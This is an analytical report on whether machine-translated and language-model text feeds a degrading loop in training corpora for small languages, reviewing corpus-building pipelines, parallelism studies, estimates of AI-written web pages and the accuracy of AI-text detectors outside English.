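# Feedback Loops of Synthetic Text in Languages with Small Web Corpora

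## Small languages on the web and how a feedback loop could form

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. English has plenty of web text. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have little, and some of what they have is *synthetic text*, which is text produced by translation software, bots that fill in templates or, more recently, language models. A feedback loop would form if models trained on synthetic text produced more of it, and the next models then trained on that. *Lost in translation* (2026), an article from the international citizen-media organisation Global Voices, gives the popular version of this worry, in which people put machine-translated pages online, often without knowing the language well enough to check them. The mistakes stay up, and AI developers collect them as samples of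 the language.

### From web page to training data

Most open training collections begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation's free archive of web pages. Its April 2026 crawl holds about 2.19 billion pages, according to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*. The foundation lists collections derived from the archive, including Google's C4 and MADLAD-400, the French-made OSCAR, and FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face. Each of these is a *corpus*, a body of text for training or study. A language's *web corpus* is the part in that language that comes from crawled pages.

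In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process of turning web crawls into a corpus for more than a thousand languages. They took 96 crawls, dating from summer 2013 to April 2024, removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and used software to extract the readable text from each page's code. They then set aside the roughly 40% of documents that an earlier project had identified as English and worked on the rest.

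Next, a classifier predicted the language of each document and attached a confidence score. The cut-off for keeping a document differs by language: it is one standard deviation below the median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili, a cut-off near 0.3 worked best, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. Language identification is still unreliable on web text. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set covering 109 languages, gives some examples of errors. One existing system labelled an English footnote about the names of Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and French headings from what looks like a lodging review as Maltese.

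The program then removes duplicates. It compares documents by their runs of five words, groups those that are nearly the same, keeps one from each group and records the group's size. Filters based on simple counts then discard documents with too much repetition, odd line endings or fewer than two of the language's most common words. Penedo and colleagues set several of the filters' thresholds by measuring what is normal in that language's Wikipedia, where one exists. Finally, they repeat some documents up to ten times, favouring the group sizes whose documents passed the filters at the highest rates. The corpus is then ready for training, in which a model processes it piece by piece and is adjusted to predict what comes next.

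None of these steps checks whether a person wrote the page. The rules catch gibberish, menus and text in the wrong language. A fluent machine translation can pass because it has common words and lines of normal length.

### How small is small

Researchers usually call a language with little training text "low-resource". *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, quantifies the term by counting words in FineWeb2.

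| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|
| Extreme-low | up to 5 million |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion |
| High | more than 100 billion |

*Small language* here means a language in either of the bottom two tiers, however many people speak it. Five million words is about fifty or sixty novels. Only eight languages in FineWeb2 have more than 100 billion words. FineWeb2 leaves out English, which has an estimated 11.5 trillion words according to *Language Data Visualization*, a chart by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI. Zamir and colleagues call their tier boundaries indicative because corpora keep growing.

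The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its tier. Icelandic has roughly 350,000 speakers and about 1.7 billion words in FineWeb2, or nearly 5,000 words per speaker. Telugu, a major language of southern India, has about 80 million native speakers and 891 million words, or about eleven words per speaker. Faroese, with perhaps 70,000 speakers, has 95 million words in 261,937 documents, according to *FineWeb-2-fao* (2025), the page for the Faroese part of the corpus. All three are small languages by the definition above, though Icelandic only just qualifies. Speaker counts are rough, because some databases count native speakers and others include people who learned the language later, but no choice of database would close the gap between Icelandic and Telugu.

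Money and institutions explain part of the mismatch. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues point to Irish, an endangered language with good digital tools because the state paid for them, and to Taiwanese Hokkien, which has tens of millions of speakers but little digital support.

Small corpora also draw on few sources. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and only 203 of them reach 10,000 documents. In 1,320 of the 1,868, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. In these languages, whoever writes the local Wikipedia supplies a good part of the text available for training a model.

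### The corpora before chatbots

These collections already contained bad text before chatbots arrived. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, to read samples from five public collections. The volunteers took up to a hundred lines from each of 205 single-language or paired-language corpora and marked each line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all. Fifteen samples had no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were usable. In mC4, a large Google collection, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

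The auditors deliberately chose the smallest corpora, so the figures do not describe a typical corpus. But they also asked the volunteers to judge leniently, which would make the samples look better than they were.

The poor quality of the smaller corpora went unnoticed partly because averaging can hide it. In mC4, 72% of lines were correct when every language counted equally, but the figure was 93% when every sentence counted equally, because more than half of the sentences are in eight big languages whose text is nearly all good. Better language identification was not an easy fix. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger classifier over the worst corpora in one collection, the median share of text in the right language rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter also discarded more than three quarters of the good sentences.

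A model may write poor Shona because its Shona training data contained Kinyarwanda. The quality of small-language corpora was already low before chatbot text was common. The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues did not estimate how much of the text machines had written, which they called an important gap. They listed machine translation, language models, and bots or templates as possible sources.

### Three kinds of synthetic text

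*Machine translation* is translation by software without a human translator. An online shop might use it to publish its product pages in forty languages, even though no one on its staff can read most of the translations.

*Template bots*, which are older and simpler, fill the gaps in a fixed sentence with values from a table, thousands of times over. Kreutzer and colleagues found the English line "The current local time in Sarasota is 89 minutes" paired with a supposed Norwegian translation that gives Miami and 86 minutes. The pair looks very much like the output of a template filled from the wrong column.

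*Language models* generate text without a source text or a template. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a Swahili article on preventing malaria and post it on a health blog. The article may have good grammar but wrong facts, or the reverse.

How synthetic text gets into a corpus matters as much as which machine wrote it. *Contamination* is synthetic text that enters without the corpus builders intending it or knowing where it is. The shop pages and the blog post would be contamination if a crawl picked them up. (Penedo and colleagues also use the word for pages in the wrong language, which is a separate problem.) *Augmentation* is synthetic text that the builders make and add on purpose. Zamir and colleagues did this for Māori and Chichewa, a language of Malawi. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite their web pages in each language, then machine-translated a matching amount of English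 educational text into that language. The Chichewa and Māori text in the final mixture was half machine translation and half human text reworked by a model. Whether this helps is a question for later. Builders who augment a corpus know what they added and can change the proportion or remove it, which they can't do with contamination. Augmented text can become contamination in another corpus if somebody posts it online without a label and a later crawl picks it up.

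### Translationese, perplexity and the tail

Three ideas recur in arguments about what synthetic text does to a model.

*Translationese* is the set of traits that distinguish translated text from text first written in the language. Human translators produce it too. The word order tends to follow the source language, the vocabulary is plainer, and idioms are translated literally. In Welsh, heavy rain is said to fall as "old women and sticks", but a careless translation from English will say it is raining cats and dogs, which a Welsh speaker who wasn't translating would not have written. Translation also biases the choice of subject, since a translated page covers whatever interested the writer of the original.

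*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppose the text has N words, and the model gives each of them, in turn, the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, judging each word from those before it. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as choosing among twenty equally likely words. Corpus builders use perplexity to clean their data. The software for *DCAD-2000* (2025), a corpus for more than 2,000 languages, computes perplexity and seven other features for each document, then removes documents that deviate from the usual pattern. Machine-written text often has low perplexity because a model mostly picks words to which it gives a high probability, so a low score doesn't prove that a text is well written or that a person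 wrote it.

The *tail* of a language is its uncommon words, verb forms and topics. It is easily lost from a small corpus. A word that occurs once in a million words will appear about eleven million times in English web text, but only about five times in a corpus of five million words. If machine text without that word replaces some of the human text in the small corpus, a model may never learn it. A word ten times rarer will most likely not appear in the small corpus at all.

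### The loop as an argument

Size is also a reason to expect problems in small languages first. A site that translated 10,000 pages of 500 words each into every language its software offers would add five million words to each language's corpus. This would enlarge the English corpus by less than one part in two million and the Faroese corpus by about 5%. It would double the corpus of a language at the top of the extreme-low tier.

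Pava and colleagues describe a related loop of scarcity, in which people write little in their language online because they lack keyboards, fonts and spell-checkers, and nobody can build those tools without that writing. The loop in this report concerns the text that does exist and who or what wrote it. The argument for this loop has four premises.

1. Much of the text in a small language on the web is synthetic.
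2. That text enters training data in quantity.
3. Training on it makes models worse in that language than they would otherwise be.
4. Those models write the next round of text, so the harm builds up.

A *generation* is one round of training a model, producing text with it, and training the next model on that text. Researchers call the decline that can follow over several generations *model collapse*, though they do not all define it the same way.

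The premises can fail separately. The first could hold without the second if the web is full of machine translation in some language but corpus builders filter most of it out. The text could also get through and do no net harm, in which case the third premise fails. That premise compares models with what they "would otherwise be", and for a small language the alternative may be a much smaller corpus, since there is no human text to replace the machine text. A model could pick up some flaws from synthetic text and still be better than one trained on the smaller corpus.

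The feedback loop depends on the fourth premise. If only the first three are true, models in that language are worse than they need to be, which harms the people who use them, but the harm could stop there. For it to grow from one generation to the next, enough of what the models write has to be published and collected again, and its faults have to outweigh any other improvements. That might not happen. Each new model might write better than the last for unrelated reasons, such as more skill carried over from English. People might keep adding text of their own, so that the human share never shrinks to nothing. Or most of the models' output might stay in private chats and never reach the web.

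## How much text in small languages is machine-translated

The first premise of the argument is that much of the web text in small languages is synthetic. The best evidence concerns machine translation, which has been free online since 1997, about 25 years longer than chatbots. Machine-translated text is hard to count directly because few web pages are labelled with who or what translated them, and automatic detection is weak. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on Swahili and Afrikaans translations without showing them any examples, and the models caught only 14% to 46% of the machine translations.

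In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), most of them at Amazon, looked for an indirect sign of machine translation. They counted the languages in which each sentence appears on the web, a number they call *multi-way parallelism*. If a professional translates an Icelandic short story into English, its sentences have a parallelism of two. If a website owner uses software to translate an English article into 30 languages, its sentences have a parallelism of 31. The study's central inference is that sentences with high parallelism were usually translated by software.

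### How the study built its corpus

The raw material was ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that an earlier project had extracted from 32 Common Crawl snapshots dating from December 2017 to February 2020. The project used a program called LASER to turn each sentence, whatever its language, into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. It then paired sentences from different languages whose lists were unusually close, without any labels marking them as translations. Each pair has a *margin score*, which measures how close the two sentences are to each other compared with their other near neighbours.

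Thompson and colleagues went through the pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest and merged those that share a sentence. Suppose the English–Spanish pair "hello" and "hola" comes first. Neither sentence is in the new corpus yet, so the pair starts a new group, called a *tuple*. If the next pair is "hello" and Portuguese "olá", then "olá" joins the tuple that already contains "hello". If "hola" and "olá" come up as a pair later, the program skips them because both are already in the corpus. A pair of "hello" and "Hola!" would add a second Spanish version. A final pass removes such near-duplicates, leaving one sentence per language in each tuple.

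The 10.9 billion pairs contain 21.7 billion sentences, but many are repeats because a sentence such as "hello" is counted once for every pair it appears in. Merging reduced them to 7.9 billion distinct sentences, and removing near-duplicates left 6.4 billion, in 2.2 billion tuples and 90 languages. Because the program skips any pair that would connect two existing tuples, a text with many translations can end up split between two tuples and seem less parallel than it is.

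### Parallelism, length and quality

Most tuples have only two languages, but because larger tuples contain more sentences each, 57.1% of all sentences are in tuples of three or more languages.

| Languages in tuple | Share of tuples | Share of sentences | Translation quality (CometQE) | Length of English sentences, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 |
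| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 |

CometQE is a model trained on human ratings to score a translation against its source, without a reference translation. The researchers scored a million sentence pairs for each of eight translation directions. Scores fell as parallelism increased in all eight, by 3.3 points for Japanese to English, 8.8 for Chinese to English, and 6.2 on average.

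Parallelism is higher in small languages, with a mean of 8.6 for the ten languages with the least data in ccMatrix and 4.0 for the ten with the most. Tuples of eight or more languages account for the difference. Some of this gap would exist even if people did all the translating, because someone who pays for a single translation will rarely choose a small language. A text translated into a small language has therefore often already been translated into larger ones, such as French and Spanish.

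The researchers also compared their corpus with all the distinct sentences in the original crawls. They found that 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones have at least one translation. These shares include originals as well as translations, because the method can't determine which sentence in a tuple came first.

### What the 57% is a share of

The 57.1% is a share of the merged corpus, which includes a sentence only if it has a match in another language. More than nine in ten English sentences have no match and are left out. Readers have often taken the figure for a share of the whole web. In an online discussion of a news story headlined *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*, one commenter wrote that the study had found "57% of ALL sentences on the Internet" to be apparently machine-translated.

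The 57.1% figure is the share of sentences in the corpus that belong to tuples of three or more languages, not the share that machines wrote. These 820 million tuples contain about 3.64 billion sentences. If each tuple includes one original, about 2.82 billion of the sentences are translations, or 44% of the corpus, and people may have made some of those. But some of the translations in two-language tuples must be machine-made too. The corpus also leaves out any machine translation for which the crawl missed the source and every other version.

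The figure also pools 90 languages of very different sizes. The study does not measure what share of all the sentences in any one language came from translation software, which would be the useful number for a small language.

### Other sources of highly parallel text

It is plausible that most text with versions in many languages is machine-translated, because human translation into thirty languages is expensive and software does it for almost nothing. But people have translated some texts into many languages, including scripture, official documents, and the menus and messages of popular software.

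For the study, professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences into twenty topics, and the results bear on these alternatives. If scripture were the main source of highly parallel text, religion should be a large topic there, but it rises only from 3.4% of sentences in two-language tuples to 5.4% in tuples of eight or more. Over the same range, law and government falls from 7.2% to 4.8%, and the two topics that cover computing and the internet fall from a combined 6.9% to 6.1%. So none of the three alternatives explains much of the pattern in the corpus as a whole.

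They may explain more in particular languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* (Burchell et al., 2025) describes the second release of HPLT, a European project that builds corpora from web crawls. In its parallel text for Xhosa, a South African language, 70% of the sentences come from religious sites. In Maltese, 68% come from addresses ending in .eu, the domain used by European Union institutions. The HPLT builders first removed pages whose code showed signs of machine translation, so these shares are probably lower on the raw web. But a Maltese sentence that exists in twenty languages could easily come from an EU regulation translated by professionals, so in languages like Maltese, parallelism alone is a poor guide to whether a person or a machine translated a sentence.

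Sentences can also match across languages by coincidence. A stock phrase like "hello" can have matches in ninety languages without anyone having translated it, and such phrases are short, as are the sentences in the largest tuples. However, Thompson and colleagues found the same fall in quality at every sentence length. If chance matches caused the fall, it should shrink or vanish among sentences of equal length.

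LASER's bias toward machine translation is another clue that highly parallel sentences are machine-translated. The team compared professional translations with the output of five online translation systems and found that LASER scored the machine output as closer to the source, by 2.8 percentage points on average. Highly parallel sentences tend to have high LASER margin scores and low CometQE scores. Bad matches would tend to score low on both measures, whereas a clumsy, literal machine translation could well score high on LASER and low on CometQE. But the same bias means that ccMatrix, which was compiled using LASER, probably overstates how much of the translated text on the web is machine-made.

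The most direct evidence is a remark, without figures, from the builders of ParaCrawl, another collection of parallel text. They told Thompson and colleagues that in small languages with popular translation software, simple rules for spotting automatic translation plug-ins remove most of the parallel text they collect. Many websites use these plug-ins to translate their pages, and the plug-ins leave recognisable traces in the page's code. This is good evidence for those languages because the rules detect the software itself and don't depend on a quality score.

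It also helps with a gap in the main study, which has CometQE scores only for English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The team chose languages in which people had rated many translations, since CometQE should be most accurate there. So they measured the link between parallelism and poor quality in these big languages and assumed that it holds in small ones. That seems reasonable to me in most cases, because a site owner who uses software for French is unlikely to hire a translator for Swahili. The Bible and EU law are exceptions.

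### Boat tips in ninety languages

Sentences that exist in many languages also differ in subject from the rest. The linguists classified 22.5% of English sentences with one translation as "conversation and opinion", compared with 40.1% of those that exist in eight or more languages.

The researchers read a hundred of these highly parallel sentences, but most were only five to ten words long and too short to tell them much, so they searched the web for the source pages. The vast majority were articles that took little knowledge or effort to write, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, deciding to be happy, or six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so the articles probably originated in English. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the publishers used software to translate them into many languages to earn more advertising revenue. They call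 the result a *selection bias*, because the text that reaches small languages is not a fair sample of what people write, even in English.

The rise from 22.5% to 40.1% may exaggerate the difference. "Conversation and opinion" was partly a catch-all label, which the linguists were told to use for a line of fiction about a warrior, for example. Short sentences give fewer clues about their topic, so more of them would get a label like this whatever their source. The web search is better evidence because it found the actual articles, but it covered only a hundred sentences, all in English, and the motive is a guess.

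English sentences with translations in many languages also had lower perplexity under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, than other English sentences of similar length, meaning they were easier for the model to predict. Cleaning a corpus by removing high-perplexity text would therefore tend to keep them.

This would matter even if the translations were perfect. From flawless Swahili versions of the boating article and a thousand others like it, a model could learn correct grammar but little about Tanzanian land law, school exams or how to treat a sick goat, and the words for these things would stay rare in the corpus. English has plenty of other text about land law and goats, but in a small corpus the advice articles can crowd out such subjects.

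### Languages and years outside the count

Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages is machine-generated. They reason that a large share of the sentences in these languages have a translation, and that most of those translations are highly parallel. However, the builders of ccMatrix published total sentence counts for only the 54 largest of its 90 languages, so nobody can calculate what share of sentences have a translation in the other 36. The conclusion is therefore least certain for the smallest languages, which matter most to the argument about feedback loops.

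Even those 36 languages are fairly well served compared with the rest. The study covers languages that are common on the web, most of which have translation software, and the researchers say they would not expect the same pattern in languages without it. Text in those languages is narrow because much of it comes from religious sites. Such sites supply 99% of the documents in HPLT's second release for Dyula, a West African trade language, 96% for Fon, spoken mainly in Benin, and 95% for Bemba, a language of Zambia. Much of this must be scripture and religious literature that people translated. The first premise is probably false for such a language, at least until translation software for it becomes popular. Translation services have added many languages since 2020, so fewer now lack software.

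The crawls are also old. The most recent is from February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Much of the machine translation in them comes from systems that were poor by current standards, because pages stay online long after translation software has improved. A count on this year's web might find more machine translation, probably with fewer obvious errors. The 6.2-point fall in quality therefore doesn't measure how well translation software works now.

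Common Crawl may overrepresent translated pages because it finds new pages by following links, and multilingual sites often link each page to its other versions. Combining 32 snapshots should reduce this effect, since the crawler had many chances to find other pages. LASER, however, misses more matches in small languages than in large ones, which would make the count of translations in small languages too low. The study does not estimate the size of either effect.

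### Later measurements

No one appears to have published a repeat of the study on newer crawls. Two later releases of HPLT include related figures, but neither gives the share of text that is machine-translated in any small language.

The second release draws on crawls from 2012 to 2023. After removing pages with signs of translation software in their code, Burchell and colleagues ran a program that sorts documents by type, such as news, opinion or machine translation. It labelled 3.3% of the remaining English documents as machine-translated. The program makes many mistakes, scoring 77% out of a possible 100% on the five languages it was trained on and 66% on eleven others. They also ran it on many other languages but published the breakdown only for English, so someone could still use the labels to count machine-translated documents in the other languages. They acknowledge that they removed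 only a limited part of the machine-generated text.

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the third release, which includes crawls up to 2025. Fluent speakers of 23 languages read random documents from it and marked text as "unnatural" if it was, for example, a list of search keywords, mostly boilerplate or a very obvious machine translation. Allowing for sampling error, the share of unnatural documents was between 0% and 5% for Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, and between 2% and 8% for Asturian, a small language of northern Spain. It was between 24% and 30% for Czech, which has far more text than either. A similar check of the second release found 3% for Scottish Gaelic.

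If crude machine translation filled the corpora of small languages, Yoruba and Gaelic should have done much worse than this. That is some evidence against the strongest version of the first premise, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. The "unnatural" category mixes several kinds of bad text, and readers applied it very differently. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural, while another marked only 1%. The category also includes only *very obvious* machine translation, so readers could leave fluent machine translation unmarked.

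The samples also came from corpora their builders had already cleaned, while Thompson and colleagues studied sentences from much rawer crawls. Both results could be right if cleaning removes most of the machine translation, or if most of what remains is good enough to go unnoticed. In the first case, the second premise of the loop fails, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether cleaning had that effect.

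A new count would now be easier for European languages. Thompson and colleagues would have preferred to study whole documents, but no suitable public corpus existed. Oepen and colleagues have since released one with about 230 million documents in English and 28 other European languages, matched across all 406 possible language pairs. It includes Maltese, Irish, Basque and Icelandic. Researchers could count how many languages each document appears in, then check a sample by hand to see whether a person or a machine translated it. The corpus has no African languages, so they could not use it to test whether the pattern holds for Yoruba or Xhosa.

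Machine translation also reaches training data without passing through the web. Oepen and colleagues used software to translate English web text into 36 languages and published the translations, labelled as such, to augment training data. The translations total about 3.3 trillion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that models process, or roughly 90 billion per language on average. Their whole crawled corpus of Basque, one of the 36 languages, has 3.2 billion tokens. A developer who wants more Basque text can now get far more of it from translation software than from the Basque web.

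## How much is written by language models, and how well detectors can tell

The 57.1% figure predates ChatGPT. The best later count is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages had text that a language model had written or revised. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

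This seems to go against the first premise. If language models write more of the English web than of the rest, there is less reason to expect a feedback loop to appear first in small languages. But the 17.0% is hard to interpret because it pools every language except English and relies on a detector that missed most of the non-English machine text in its test set.

### Five million pages

Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. They divided the websites in each snapshot into six bands by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with links from many other well-linked sites. They sampled up to 20,000 sites per snapshot across the bands, then picked pages at random within each site. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of text, or about 80 English words. The sample contained 5,118,347 pages, and they weighted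 the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the crawl.

Two programs scored the pages. The main one, an open model from the detection company Pangram, scored every page. Pangram trained it on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. The other, Binoculars, scored only pages containing some English. It needs no labelled examples and uses a pair of related language models to measure how predictable a text is.

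| Pages | Share of all pages | With AI text, August 2026 | Rise per year, February 2023 to January 2025 | Rise per year, January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 2.7 points | 9.2 points |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 3.7 points | 4.8 points |
| All pages | 100% | 23.6% | 4.6 points | 8.1 points |

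These rates imply that about 2% of pages without English had AI text in February 2023, and 9% to 10% did in January 2025. English-only pages passed 17% in early 2025, so by this measure pages without English are about a year and a half behind.

AI text was more common on pages in the least-linked band (27.5%) than in the most-linked (11.6%), and on .com pages (29.5%) than on .edu and .gov pages (about 6%). The gap between languages remained when Visokay and colleagues gave each language group the same mix of site types, link scores and page lengths. After that adjustment, AI text was on 32.5% of English-only pages and 16.8% of pages without English.

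The count includes text that a model only edited, so an Icelandic blog post whose spelling was corrected by a chatbot counts the same as a fully generated article. It also counts pages, while the first premise is about amounts of text. AI text was on 30.2% of long pages (300 words or more) and 15.2% of short ones (under 150), so its share of all words may be higher than its share of pages. But detectors work better on long texts, and the study assumes they catch the same share of machine text at every length, so part of that difference could come from the detectors.

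### Correcting for detector errors

The share of pages that a detector flags isn't the share that machines wrote. Its *sensitivity* is the share of machine texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. Flags come from both kinds of text:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

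true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of the pages in some language and has a specificity of 0.98. Both figures are invented. The numerator is then 0.03, and the result depends on the sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues measured the sensitivities below, except the first, on non-English test texts.

| Detector | Sensitivity | True share if 5% of pages are flagged |
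|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical good detector | 0.90 | 3.4% |
| Pangram 4, the company's paid detector | 0.708 | 4.4% |
| Pangram's open model | 0.363 | 8.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.151 | 22.9% |

So the same 5% could mean that machines wrote 3% or 23% of the pages. Binoculars did so badly outside English that Visokay and colleagues did not run it on the non-English pages, so the 17.0% comes from Pangram's open model alone.

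Low sensitivity also magnifies any error in the specificity. With the open model's sensitivity of 0.363, lowering the specificity in the example from 0.98 to 0.97 cuts the estimated true share from 8.7% to 6.0%, and lowering it to 0.95 cuts the estimate to zero. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the detector flags human and machine text equally often, and the share can't be calculated because the formula's denominator is zero.

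To measure specificity, Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on the 30 snapshots from before January 2022. Language models had written very little of the web by then, so the researchers treated nearly every flag as a false alarm. They had set the open model's threshold to flag 1% of human test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. As a check, they ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

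Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a set of web pages known to be machine-written. The team's figure of 0.363 for languages other than English comes from a test set of 2,782 machine texts in Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian and Urdu, written by models from around 2023. They regard it as a lower limit, since Pangram 4 caught nearly twice as many of the same texts.

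### How firm the 17% is

The study's full statistical model gives each error rate a range instead of the fixed value used in the formula, and it lets the detectors' accuracy change once, after the old snapshots end. For non-English pages, the fitted model raised the open model's sensitivity from 0.363 to roughly 0.55. This lowers the estimate, because a more sensitive detector misses less machine text.

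The appendices include 16 other versions of the model. Leaving out the change in accuracy raises the non-English share to 22.3%, but that version fits the data much worse. A version without any trend over time gives 3.5% and fits worse still. The remaining versions give between 13.3% and 18.4%, and their English-only figure is between 32.2% and 33.6%.

The non-English figure varies more because it depends on a single detector. A yearly rise in flagged pages could come from more AI text or from better detection. The flags alone can't distinguish these, so the estimate depends on the model's starting assumptions. English-only pages have the higher share of AI text in every version, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

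However, all the versions rely on the same test set, which has no French, Spanish, Japanese or Dutch. In fact, 55.5% of the sampled non-English pages are in languages for which the team had no test texts at all. If false alarms are rare outside English, as the fitted model implies, a sensitivity of about 0.29 instead of 0.55 would close the gap with English. A sensitivity that low seems unlikely to me for all the other languages taken together, but it would not be surprising for a particular small language.

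### Small languages inside the pool

Even a perfect detector would not show how much AI text each language contains if its results were pooled across languages. The appendices report the detectors' accuracy for each language in the test set, but give a separate estimate of AI text only for English. Visokay and colleagues caution that the pooled figure does not describe any individual language.

Small languages hardly affect the total. Oepen and colleagues built a web corpus with 11 billion non-English documents, of which 725 million are Spanish and 3.2 million are Basque. If Basque has a similar share of Common Crawl, about 0.03%, the 17.0% would be at most 0.03 percentage points higher if chatbots had written every Basque page than if they had written none.

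The sample is also too small to split by language. It averages 72,000 pages per snapshot, perhaps eight of them in Basque. Combining the 36 snapshots since ChatGPT came out would give a few hundred Basque pages. Visokay and colleagues plan to release the page texts and detector scores, so someone could attempt a rough estimate for a language the size of Basque, but not for Faroese.

Some small-language pages may not be in the non-English group. Common Crawl's language labels can reflect menus and footers, so a Welsh page with an English menu could count as bilingual, the group in which the growth of AI text sped up most after January 2025. Another 1.7% of pages have no language label, and their estimated AI share is 27.8%, plus or minus about six points. These could include pages in languages that the labelling software doesn't recognise, though the study doesn't examine this.

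There seems to be no published estimate of how much text in any small language is AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues compare their work with earlier studies of web pages, Wikipedia articles and scientific writing, but the web studies cover only English. One found that nearly half of the English-language articles in a Common Crawl sample were mainly AI-generated. Another put the share at about 35% of new English pages by mid-2025.

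Small languages quite possibly do have less chatbot text. Chatbots write many of them less well than English, and a page in Faroese can't earn much from advertising. But cheap machine translation reached small languages despite their small audiences, and generated articles could too. The pooled figure is weak evidence for or against this.

### Detectors on Kazakh and other languages

Estimating how much of a language's text is machine-written would require a detector tested in that language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) reports such a test for Kazakh. The test used 3,811 human-written passages from encyclopedia articles, news, general web pages and student essays, all from before ChatGPT. The machine-written text came from nine systems, two of them adapted for Kazakh.

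Five free detectors trained on English were close to useless. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages and 52.2% of the machine ones. Another flagged nothing. The other three flagged machine text slightly more often than human text, by eight to ten percentage points. When Ozaman reset each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. At that setting the denominator of the correction formula is almost zero, so the detectors could not support an estimate for Kazakh, no matter how many pages they scored.

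Binoculars caught 50.3% of the machine text from four of the systems when it used a pair of models from Google's Gemma family, but only 1.3% when it used a pair from Alibaba's Qwen family. We can therefore infer little about a detector's sensitivity in a new language without knowing which models it uses.

Training detectors on Kazakh helped most. The multilingual model mDeBERTa, trained on Ozaman's examples, caught 98.8% of the text from the four systems it had learned from and flagged 0.8% of human text. But it caught only 47.1% of the text from KazLLM and 62.7% from Sherkala, the two systems adapted to Kazakh. These figures are based on 85 and 75 passages, respectively. Both systems are also smaller than the others, so their adaptation to Kazakh may not be why the detector missed more of their text. Still, if local models become popular in a language, a detector trained on global ones could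 miss much of their output.

The trained detector also failed when the alphabet changed. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet, and when Ozaman converted the machine-written passages to the new letters, the detector caught none of them. Converting them back to Cyrillic before scoring raised the detection rate to 99%. The test used automatic conversion, so text that people type in Latin letters could be harder to detect.

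Ozaman also read a random sample of 52 passages from the human side and judged only 33 of them sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation. One reader's judgment of 52 passages isn't enough to estimate a reliable rate for the Kazakh web, but it does show that clean human text for training a detector is hard to find, even among pages older than ChatGPT.

Results from larger languages are similar. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) describe detectors as almost unusable outside English, and found that training on Central European languages worked best for those languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compared detectors on 18 languages and found that competing methods largely failed, especially on non-Latin scripts and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. Its own method, which compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling,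 missed 8.7% of machine texts on average and flagged almost no human ones. Detection outside English is therefore possible, but the 18 languages are mostly large European ones, plus Arabic and Chinese. Tests are beginning to cover languages with less text, such as Telugu, which *IndicDetect* (2026) includes along with Hindi and Tamil.

### Machine translation counts as human

The study by Visokay and colleagues can't count older machine translation, because it treats pages from before 2022 as human. For example, a machine-translated Swahili page that was posted in 2018 and is still online would add nothing to the estimate if the detector missed it. If the detector flags pages like it, it also flags them in the old snapshots, and the model subtracts those flags as false alarms.

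AI detectors seem not to flag machine-translated pages. Pangram 4 checked 4,724 old pages that were not in English and flagged at most two. The snapshots containing these pages overlap in time with the crawls in which Thompson and colleagues found so much apparent machine translation. Unless the sample happened to miss nearly all of that text, the detector doesn't recognise it.

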